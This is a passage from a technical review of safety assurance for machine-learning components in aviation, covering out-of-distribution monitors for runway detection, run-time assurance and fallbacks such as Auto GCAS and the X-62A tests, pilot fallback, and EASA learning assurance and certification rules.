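The experiment also used a very small detector and a strict overlap threshold, both of which raise the error rate. It processed each image separately, whereas a landing system receives a stream of images and could use it to bridge a short gap or detect a runway that jumps between frames. A better detector would lower all the error rates, but it might also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use.

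### Noise, fog and blur

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The design-domain monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows residual hazard followed by availability cost.

| Change to the images | Errors without monitors | Input monitor | Model-scope monitor |
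|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 0% / 67.9% | 28.0% / 11.4% |
| Gaussian noise, severe | 81.6% | 0% / 18.4% | 76.9% / 8.5% |
| Brightness, mild | 28.1% | 4.3% / 57.2% | 21.5% / 8.5% |
| Fog, severe | 29.3% | 1.2% / 66.6% | 21.3% / 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% / 13.4% | 32.6% / 10.8% |

Under mild noise, the input monitor removes every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images, including more than two thirds on which the detector was right. The result is similar in severe fog. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. That is reasonable for a broken camera but less so for an airport where fog is common, because the monitor would make the system unusable for days at a time.

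The model-scope monitor does worse under noise than rejecting images at random. It accepts 84.7% of the mildly noisy images, and the detector is wrong on 33% of those, compared with 32% without a monitor. Under severe noise, the detector is wrong on 89% of the images the monitor accepts. One likely reason is that the monitor checks the numbers behind each box the detector draws, so it has nothing to check when noise makes the detector miss the runway altogether.

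Both monitors mostly miss frosted blur at medium severity. The input monitor catches less than a sixth of the errors, presumably because the blur leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their usual ranges.

### Limits on learning what is unfamiliar

Better scores might improve these results, but no score can work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied the problem mathematically. A learning algorithm receives only familiar examples and must choose a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs. If $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs in operation, the rule's overall error is

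$$R=(1-\pi)\,R_{\text{in}}+\pi\,R_{\text{out}}$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is its error on familiar inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ its error on unfamiliar ones. The problem counts as learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available rule as the examples increase, for every case under consideration.

Training only on familiar inputs cannot guarantee that a monitor learns the best rule for rejecting unfamiliar ones if the two can overlap. Suppose a dark spot appears on 1% of good castings and on every casting with a new defect. If one casting in a thousand has the defect, most spotted castings are good, and accepting them causes fewer errors. If one in ten has it, rejecting them causes fewer errors. Engineers cannot tell which case applies from photographs of good castings, however many they have. The proof assumes that the available rules include one with no errors on familiar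 inputs and one with none on unfamiliar inputs. This is a mild assumption for a monitor that only accepts or rejects, because accepting everything satisfies the first condition and rejecting everything satisfies the second.

Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, the problem remains unlearnable under three further assumptions: for every input, some available rule rejects it; there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept; and the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the rules can fit. Ordinary neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, and for monitors that apply softmax or energy scores to them, the problem without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but a grey picture of just 1,000 pixels has about $10^{2408}$ possible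 versions, so no dataset could cover them.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that a monitor can learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if the two are always more than some known distance $\tau$ apart. The monitor accepts an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples fill in the space. But filling the space can take very many examples. If engineers divide the range of each number describing an input into ten steps, there are 100 cells to fill with two numbers and 10 billion with ten.

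These theorems show that a monitor's success depends on an assumption about the unfamiliar inputs, and engineers can't check that assumption using familiar data. They don't prove that a monitor for a particular camera must fail. A gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is plausible if they are runways and pictures of house numbers, but much less plausible if they are sound castings and castings with hairline cracks.

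### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually set the threshold using familiar data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the procedure for nearest neighbours. The engineer chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, calculates the distance for every reference image, and sets the threshold so that only that share of the images lies beyond it. Researchers often allow 5%, which is about 30 false alarms a minute for a camera that takes ten images a second.

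This procedure sets the false alarm rate but doesn't show how many unfamiliar images the monitor will catch. Suppose familiar images have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while foggy images average 3 and images with glare average 1, with the same spread. A threshold that allows 5% false alarms catches 91% of the foggy images but only 26% of those with glare. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% reduces those figures to 46% and 2%. Without example images of fog and glare, the engineer couldn't tell how well the monitor detects either.

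Even the false-alarm rate may change once the monitor is in service. Dario and colleagues give an example cut-off of 1% for the four image properties. If it applies at both ends of each range, the input monitor should reject at most 8% of training images. It rejected 19.1% of the unaltered test images. Some of these lay outside the landing cone, but the training images also came from only 22 runways, too few to show how much brightness and texture vary between airports. A strict threshold needs even more data. If the threshold were one in a thousand, only one or two of the experiment's 1,458 validation images would lie beyond it, so its position would depend almost entirely on those images.

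Examples of failures can improve a monitor. Liu and colleagues retrained their classifier with a large collection of unrelated photographs and penalised it for assigning them low energy. The share of unfamiliar images it accepted fell from 33% to 3%. But a factory can't collect images of a defect that has never occurred, and artificial images may differ from the real defect. A sensible precaution is to set the threshold using some kinds of failure and test it on others, which gives some indication of how the monitor might handle unforeseen failures.

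### Recent results for landing and inspection

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* reports one of the highest recent scores for a landing monitor. Its network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers broke each description down into a combination of at most eight patterns from a set of 512 that recur across patches. They classed a pattern as content if it appeared about equally often in images from all four sources, and as style if it appeared mainly in some of them. Content patterns tended to respond to runway markings and edges, and style patterns to the look of a particular simulator or satellite map.

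The monitor rejects an image if too few of the expected patterns appear in it. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 with only 34 patterns. A reviewer can look at the image patches behind each pattern, whereas a distance in 384 dimensions is hard to inspect.

The score is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the images the monitor had to reject were crops that did not contain the runway. The test did not measure whether the monitor rejects images in which the runway is visible but the network misplaces a corner, which is the more dangerous error. The balance of content and style also did not predict accuracy well. A network without pretraining relied on content patterns almost as much as the pretrained one (80% against 82%), but its typical corner error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9.

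Valentin and colleagues instead modelled their check of runway geometry on satellite navigation. A satellite receiver can detect a faulty signal because it receives more signals than it needs to calculate a position, and four runway corners likewise give more information than is needed to calculate the aircraft's position. Engineers can set the threshold for this check from the expected size of the corner errors, without collecting unfamiliar images. The check still depends on the network's own uncertainty estimates, and Valentin and colleagues say their methods meet only a fraction of the overall requirements.

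In factories, the inspection detector often doubles as the monitor for unfamiliar inputs, as PatchCore does, so the scores given earlier, including those with SPARC's correction, directly measure how well the monitor works. A factory can send rejected parts to a human inspector and use the results to adjust the threshold, whereas an aircraft on final approach has to act on each rejection within seconds.

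## What takes over when a learned component is rejected

In run-time assurance, an untrusted controller, such as a learned component, normally runs the aircraft or robot. If a trusted monitor rejects the controller's output, a simple, trusted fallback takes over while there is still time to prevent an accident. Such systems have saved about a dozen F-16 pilots from flying into the ground, though in those cases the untrusted controller was the pilot. They fail if the monitor's sensors are wrong, if the fallback can't cope with the conditions, or if the switch comes too late. People may also turn them off if false alarms are frequent.

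### From Simplex to an aviation standard

According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, researchers proposed the Simplex architecture in 1998, and Lui Sha described it in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". A Simplex system pairs a high-performance controller that engineers haven't fully verified with a simpler one that they have. A monitor selects which controller's commands reach the motors. Because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the high-performance controller works, developers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the argument, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

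According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback in the traditional Simplex design kept control permanently once it took over. Newer designs can hand control back, but they need a rule to prevent rapid switching back and forth. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses Simplex as a foundation for learned systems, partly because complete verification of realistic systems still isn't feasible.

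The standards body ASTM turned the idea into requirements for drones in 2017 and revised them in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. The monitor must act at a threshold set inside the limits that the aircraft must never break, so that the fallback has room to work. Designers must account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They must also calculate the conditions that the protection covers:

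$$D_{\text{RTA}}=\Big(\bigcup_i D_{\text{RF}_i}\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcup_j D_{\text{M}_j}\Big)$$

Here $D_{\text{RF}_i}$ is the set of conditions in which engineers have shown that fallback $i$ keeps the aircraft safe, and $D_{\text{M}_j}$ is the set in which monitor $j$ detects misbehaviour. Suppose a drone's monitor works only in daylight and its fallback, a vertical landing, works only over open ground. The learned controller may then fly the drone only in daylight over open ground, unless the designers add another monitor or fallback.

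Run-time assurance works better for a controller whose mistakes show up in height, distance or speed than for a runway finder whose wrong answers look normal. Engineers can specify the conditions in which an altimeter works, but they can't do this for a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images, because they don't know which errors it will miss.

Nagarajan and colleagues state that the monitor, switch and fallback need the same assurance level that the learned controller would otherwise have needed. If a wrong command could destroy the aircraft, all three must reach level A. The fallback can perform worse than the learned controller, but it must be safe everywhere the learned controller operates.

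### The last moment to brake

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at $v=20$ metres per second. Its monitor and motors take $t_r=0.5$ seconds to react, and it can brake at $a=5$ metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}=10+40=50\ \text{metres}$$

One more second of delay adds 20 metres, for a total of 70.

The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback can still prevent an accident. For this drone, it consists of all combinations of distance and speed that leave enough room to stop:

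$$S=\Big\{(d,v)\ \Big|\ d\ge v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}\Big\}$$

At 30 metres from the wall, the highest recoverable speed is 15 metres per second. A drone flying at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the wall, has not hit anything yet, but it is already outside the set of recoverable states. Even if the monitor acts at once, the drone will reach the wall at 10 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues give the more extreme example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

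The learned controller's output may not reveal this danger. "Continue at 20 metres per second" is a sensible command in open air, but near the wall it can take the drone past the 50-metre point. A check for unusual commands would accept it in both places. The monitor should instead calculate the state that the command would lead to and accept the command only if that state is still recoverable. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone moves 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch when the drone is between 50 and 52 metres from the wall.

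For most aircraft, no simple formula describes the recoverable set. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state, and check that the aircraft stays within limits and ends in a state it can maintain, such as a hover or a holding circle. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can replace advance verification of the fallback. If the fallback's newest plan fails the check, the aircraft follows the last plan that passed. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and errors tend to grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

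### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

The best operational evidence for run-time assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to meet the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

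In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The student's F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A few seconds' delay would have been fatal because the aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet per second.

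The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The counts may differ only because the pages were written at different times. The system also saved an F-22 over Alaska, completing the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

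These rescues show that a simple fallback can work in real emergencies, but calculating its success rate also requires knowing how many times it should have acted and did not. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the fallback can prevent 98% of F-16 ground-collision deaths. If a learned controller headed for the ground once in 1,000 hours and the protection failed one time in 50, the aircraft would still crash about once in 50,000 hours. This is why ASTM tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor controller.

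The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, followed by not interfering with the pilot and then by preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From this, the designers concluded that pilots would not regard a recovery by the system as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's warning that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore accepted a narrow margin so that pilots would leave the system on.

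### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that can run experimental flight software. In tests for DARPA, the US military's research agency, it flew the first dogfights between an F-16 flown by learned controllers and one flown by a human, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). The controllers had learned to fight in "billions" of simulations, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the two pilots on board never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024).

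The flights show that a learned controller can fly a fighter through hard manoeuvres under supervision, but they are weak evidence of reliability. Even if 21 identical flights had passed without a takeover, the true rate of flights needing one could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. The actual flights varied, because the team tried several controllers and made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. They also provide little evidence about perception. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that VISTA does not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents.

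The safety pilots' switch may have offered little protection when the aircraft were closest. Kohler reports that they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision. Nobody can reliably notice and correct a wrong turn in that time, so safety must have depended on acting earlier and on the rules of the exercise.

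In September 2024, the X-62A tested an automatic safeguard with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends the pilot's command $k_d$ with a backup command $k_b$ instead of switching abruptly:

$$k=(1-\lambda)\,k_d+\lambda\,k_b,\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

$h$ measures how far the aircraft is inside its recoverable set, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the blend changes near the edge. $\lambda$ rises from almost zero deep inside the set, where the pilot has almost full control, to 1 at the edge, where the backup, a level 180-degree turn, has full control. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.25 when the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second to the right and the backup commands 20 to the left, the aircraft rolls right at 25 degrees per second.

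The system completed all 14 tests over five flights, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits it enforced. In one test, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb and dive out of that band. In another, the measured g-force exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to the corrected command. A small overshoot is harmless in such a test but might not be if the limit were there to keep the aircraft clear of terrain. The calculations also ignored wind.

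The learned controllers flew with human pilots as their fallback, and the automatic safeguard flew with a human at the controls, so neither series tested whether an automatic fallback can save a fighter when a learned controller makes an error. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related safeguard that kept a neural network within its limits, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. In June 2025, Saab and the defence company Helsing announced that a learned agent had flown a Gripen E fighter on three flights, again with a pilot on board.

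### What an error in the chain costs

The drone from the braking example shows what happens when one part of the protection is slightly wrong. In each row, the monitor orders braking when its range sensor reads 50 metres.

| Error | Reading at which braking should begin | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 m | 0 |
| Braking is 4 m/s² instead of 5, for example because of a tailwind | 60 m | 9 m/s |
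| The range sensor reads 10 metres too long | 60 m | 10 m/s |
| The reaction takes one second longer | 70 m | 14 m/s |

Designers can allow for such errors with a larger margin if they know how big the errors may be. A sensor that fails completely is more dangerous. A faulty navigation unit could in principle make Auto GCAS roll a fighter upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system must not act when a part it relies on has failed, which leaves the pilot without protection.

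The protection can also fail when the monitor and the learned controller share a sensor, because glare that misleads the controller may also blind the monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends that the two use different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

A monitor that waits longer before acting raises fewer false alarms but responds later to real problems. If it waits for a full second of suspicious readings, it will ignore many brief glitches, but this drone will need another 20 metres. If it acts at once, the drone may land too often. A factory robot can stop unnecessarily at little risk, but a drone that lands early can injure people. Suppose false alarms force one delivery flight in 100 to land early, and one early landing in 1,000 injures somebody. A service making 6,000 deliveries a day would then injure someone about every 17 days through false alarms alone.

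### A contingency landing that hit a cart

Amazon's MK30 drone responds to unexpected obstacles, other aircraft and bad weather with a safe contingent landing, in which it looks for a clear spot and lands early, according to FLYING. Amazon tested this fallback at Pendleton, Oregon, on 21 February 2025, and the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes the sequence of events.

Amazon's staff had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area. While the MK30 hovered above it, an employee deliberately flew another drone overhead. The MK30 detected that drone, descended, struck the cart on the way down and came to rest on the ground nearby. It then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The impact damaged its fuselage and upper wing struts, but nobody was hurt. The sky was clear, the wind was 6 knots, and Amazon reported no earlier mechanical failure.

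The MK30 hit the cart and later the ground, but not the other drone. The NTSB gave the probable cause as a failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Its report doesn't establish whether the perception system detected the cart or why the drone took off again, and it mentions no learned component.

The drone failed after it had detected the traffic and switched to its fallback. Finding clear ground to land on depends on perception, the kind of task that made a fallback necessary. The second take-off is at least as worrying, because a drone on the ground can safely stay there. Two months earlier, two MK30s had cut their motors in mid-air because of a wrong altitude reading. Nothing published links the two failures, but any landing fallback needs a reliable way to tell whether the drone is on the ground.

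One staged test cannot show how often a controlled landing fails. The landing worked after the Waco cable strike damaged the drone's propellers, but the Michigan cable strike ended in a crash. This fallback needs enough working propellers, so it is better at avoiding a collision than at recovering from one.

### The pilot as fallback

F3269 allows a human to act as the fallback, and most test programmes for autonomous aircraft rely on a safety pilot. The pilot must notice the problem, work out what the aircraft is doing and then fly it by hand. If a remote pilot took five seconds to react, the drone in the braking example would need 140 metres to stop.

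Five seconds is also how long the designers of the collision-warning system TCAS assumed pilots would take to begin a manoeuvre after its first command. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2007) compares this assumption with real responses to "climb" commands. Only 13% of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24% moved the opposite way, in some cases perhaps because they could see the other aircraft. A pilot who has to diagnose a rejected neural network has a harder task than these pilots, who were already flying and had been told exactly what to do.

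The crash of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009 involved no machine learning, but it shows how hard it can be for a crew to work out what is happening after automation disconnects. Ice blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed probes over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew had pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft, and they never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. A monitor that rejects a learned component in unusual conditions may also hand control to the crew just when the instruments are least reliable.

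Lack of practice makes this worse, though it affects some skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A fallback pilot needs those skills most, but will use them less often as the automation improves.

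*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) proposes a monitor that learns from simulated flights to predict when a test pilot is about to break a safety limit, so that the pilot can abandon the manoeuvre in time. Its alerts are reliable only if the simulated flights resemble the real one.

The time a pilot has to respond depends on the task. A pilot has minutes to reject a poor cruising altitude suggested by a learned adviser, but an airliner on final approach at 200 feet, descending at 700 feet per minute, is about 17 seconds from the ground. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learned autopilot with an automatic fallback and the pilot as a second fallback. On an approach, the automatic fallback could start a climb, and the pilot could take over once the aircraft is safely clear of the ground.

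## Learning assurance, the safety case and approval in aviation

Before a company can sell an aircraft system with a learned component, a regulator has to accept the company's evidence that the component, monitor and fallback are safe enough together. Because developers can't trace a trained network's behaviour to individual requirements, EASA relies on learning assurance, which focuses on the data and the training. Learning assurance catches many ordinary mistakes, but it depends on the data representing the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, which developers can support with evidence but never fully prove. In early December 2026, the main European rules were still proposals, and there was no public record of EASA or the FAA approving a safety-critical learned component for a civil aircraft.

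### From a V to a W

In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements, work on inputs that were not in its training data and tolerate disturbances such as sensor noise. The idea draws heavily on a joint project with Daedalean, whose report EASA described as "a first major step".

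Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements running down one side and tests running up the other. EASA's process has two Vs, which form a W. The left-hand V runs from requirements down to data and training, then up to tests of the trained network. The right-hand V covers converting that network into software for the aircraft's computer and testing the result. EASA illustrates the process with Daedalean's landing guidance system for light aircraft. The system uses a camera in the nose to find hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility, and a display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path.

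The developers start with the operational design domain (ODD). They list altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather for the aircraft, and brightness and contrast for the camera. Experts then review the list of parameters, their ranges and the links between them. The developers must also write requirements for monitoring the domain and detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. This step records the conditions that the network is not claimed to handle, but it provides no evidence about a condition that every reviewer overlooked, such as glare from a solar farm. EASA's example tests this step only weakly, because the projects behind it never wrote complete requirements.

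Data management comes next. The developers must be able to trace every image to its origin and reproduce every change they made to it. In the runway example, annotators mark the four corners of the runway in each image, and reviewers check their work partly by statistical sampling. The images form three sets: one for training, one for choosing between versions of the network (the validation set) and one for the final test. A separate group creates the test set, and the developers cannot see it while they work. The test set deliberately includes some runways that the network has never seen, which provides evidence about one kind of unfamiliar input, a new runway in ordinary conditions.

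The developers also have to show that the data are complete and representative. To check completeness, they can divide the range of each parameter into intervals and count the images that fall into each combination of intervals. To check representativeness, they can use standard statistical tests to compare the distribution of altitude or brightness in the data with the distribution expected in service. EASA admits that such tests may not be enough for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It suggests adding a program that estimates whether a whole set of images comes from the right distribution. But the developers have to supply unfamiliar images to test that program, so it has the same limitation as a runtime monitor.

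During training, the developers record the network's design, settings and results. They repeat the training on different subsets of the images to see whether the outcome depends on a few of them. If the retrained networks disagree about runways near water, for example, there are probably too few images of such runways. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data, but concedes that bounds for large networks are often too loose to use. Developers who start from a public pretrained network must still take these steps, although they rarely have full records of the photographs it was trained on.

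Testers then run the trained network on the test set, as well as on noisy images, rare combinations of conditions, snow, fog, inputs from outside the domain and adversarial inputs. This step gives the most direct evidence of how the network performs in unfamiliar conditions, but only those that the testers thought of. If the network fails and the developers correct it, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

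Moving the network onto the aircraft can change its behaviour again. Engineers may round the weights so that the network fits on a smaller computer, or run the calculations on a different kind of chip. They have to show that the converted network keeps the properties of the original, for instance by running the same test images through both. If the results agree, that is good evidence that the conversion worked, but the two versions could still differ on images unlike any in the test.

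Finally, the developers check the checking, a step that EASA calls "verification of verification". They confirm that the test procedures were correct, that the data cover the domain and that they have measured performance for every pair of domain parameters. Coverage of pairs is much weaker than it sounds. With eight parameters and five intervals for each, there are

$$\binom{8}{2}\times5^2=700\qquad\text{and}\qquad 5^8=390{,}625$$

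pairs of intervals and complete combinations respectively. Fewer than 50 well-chosen images can include all 700 pairs, yet they leave out more than 99.9% of the combinations. Many of those are impossible or harmless, but a failure that needs a low sun, high contrast and a sideways offset all at once could easily be among the rest.

### An argument about a landing

The W-shaped process produces hundreds of documents, and the developer uses a safety case to explain why, together, they show that the system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues describe it as the most widely used way to decide whether an autonomous system is safe enough, and say the developer must maintain it for as long as the system operates.

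AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), guidance from the University of York, provides patterns for such arguments. The developer starts from a hazard of the whole system and works out what the learned component must do to avoid it. Claims about the data, training, tests and installed system then support the conclusion that the component meets this requirement. A shortened argument for the runway display might look like this, with invented figures.

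| Claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| In daylight and good visibility, the display does not make landings unacceptably dangerous | Safety assessment of the aircraft and crew | Pilots trust the display more than the view outside |
| This is true if a runway corner is badly misplaced for over a second in fewer than one approach in 10,000 | Simulated approaches with deliberate errors | Smaller errors in one direction also lead the aircraft off its path |
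| The training and test images represent these approaches | Coverage counts, label checks and statistical tests | Both sets lack a condition that matters |
| The network meets the requirement on the test images | Results from independent testers | The test images influenced the design |
| The installed system recognises unsuitable conditions, and the pilot can then land without it | Monitor tests, simulator trials and flight records | The monitor accepts a confident error |

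The claim about the data is the weakest, because the test results depend on it and so cannot confirm it. The results measure how often the network fails on images like those in the test set. If the training and test sets both lack an important condition, the network may fail whenever that condition occurs, and the test score will not reflect those failures.

Even a carefully chosen test set can easily lack such a condition. Suppose 2% of runways have a solar farm beside them, and developers pick 79 runways at random, the number in LARD's synthetic test set. The chance that none of them has a solar farm nearby is

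$$0.98^{79}\approx0.20$$

If ten unrelated features are each this common, the test set will lack two of them on average. The developers would need 149 runways for a 95% chance of including a given one. This calculation overstates the coverage because it assumes random sampling, whereas companies usually collect images where it is convenient to fly.

The monitor may not catch what the data missed, because the developers tested it on conditions they knew about. A condition they overlooked can therefore undermine both the claim that the data are adequate and the claim that the monitor will catch what they missed. This resembles a common-cause failure, but in the safety argument instead of the machine. The results on LARD give little reassurance, since the three monitors tested there together missed about half of the detector's errors.

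A better reply is to claim less. Hodge and colleagues accept that the data will not cover some part of any ODD, so a claim of complete coverage is false. A developer could instead seek approval for only 50 named airports and film approaches to each one in several seasons. The product would be less useful, but the remaining gaps, such as new buildings or fresh paint, would be fewer and easier to look for.

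### The rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act applies to aviation through the sector's own law, as it now does to machinery. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

EASA's first response, published on 10 November 2025, was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation. The specifications are generic, so they don't by themselves change the rules for aircraft, pilots or airports. A second proposal is to connect them to those rules, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) said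 it would follow in 2026. The regulations EASA lists for amendment include those on pilot licensing, aerodromes and drone airspace. When EASA described its recent work to Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026, it listed the first proposal but not the second.

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. At level 0, AI processes information in the background, and at level 1 it assists a person who makes the decisions. A level 2 system can decide and act by itself, under the oversight of a person who can override it. At level 3, people have little or no part in the operation as it happens. The runway display is level 1, but connecting it to the autopilot would raise it to level 2 or 3. A system's level does not show how critical it is, because a display that only informs the pilot can still contribute to a crash.

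The concept paper of March 2024 is guidance for applicants, not law, and covers levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA proposed a new issue. According to EASA (2026), it adds level 3, as well as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from stated knowledge). Comments closed on 12 August. The draft industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, would give developers a more detailed route to compliance.

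| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Automation and learning covered | Highest criticality for aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance | Levels 1 and 2; supervised and unsupervised learning | DAL C, or D for unsupervised learning |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation closed | Adds level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Scaled to risk |
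| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Levels 1 and 2; supervised and unsupervised learning | Initially limited |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft; supervised learning only | DAL C |

The draft standard and EASA's concept paper differ on air traffic control software, which has its own assurance levels, with level 1 the strictest. The standard covers level 2, but the concept paper initially excludes it. A developer could therefore follow the standard completely and EASA might still not accept the application.

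The limit on criticality affects even EASA's own example. The runway display can contribute to failures that EASA grades as hazardous, which normally call for DAL B. To keep the learned component at DAL C, designers would presumably have to add an independent safeguard, such as a comparison with satellite navigation. EASA does not let them lower the level by rearranging the parts inside the component.

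ED-324 is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group's page, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. Supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are planned for mid-2027, so the first users may have to use the standard for months without them.

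The FAA, by contrast, works through individual applications, such as Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude adviser, rather than writing a general framework first. A speaker on the industry panel that Evans covered described this as "building from concrete examples". The first applicant can start without waiting for the framework, but later applicants may learn little from an agreement written for somebody else's product. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the two regulators' policies complementary but different, and recommend harmonising them or finding ways for them to coexist. Until then, a company that sells on both sides of the Atlantic may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one network.

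### Approvals that keep moving

Daedalean once planned to have traffic detection and landing guidance approved at level C in 2023, then upgraded to level B, for emergency landings without a pilot, in 2024. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that the date for the company's PilotEye system had moved to late 2024 or early 2025. A later forecast of the end of 2025 has also passed. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first European approvals within 12 months, perhaps for a system that warns of runway overruns and then for traffic detection.

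Gouverneur told Scerri in mid-2025 that Daedalean had developed a certification method with both EASA and the FAA. That was progress, but agreeing on a method does not mean a regulator has found that a product complies with it. The planned emergency landing system would now also exceed EASA's initial limit on criticality.

More autonomous systems are further off. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, as saying that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035. Level 3A is the form of level 3 in which a person can still intervene. He gives 2050 for systems with no human involvement.

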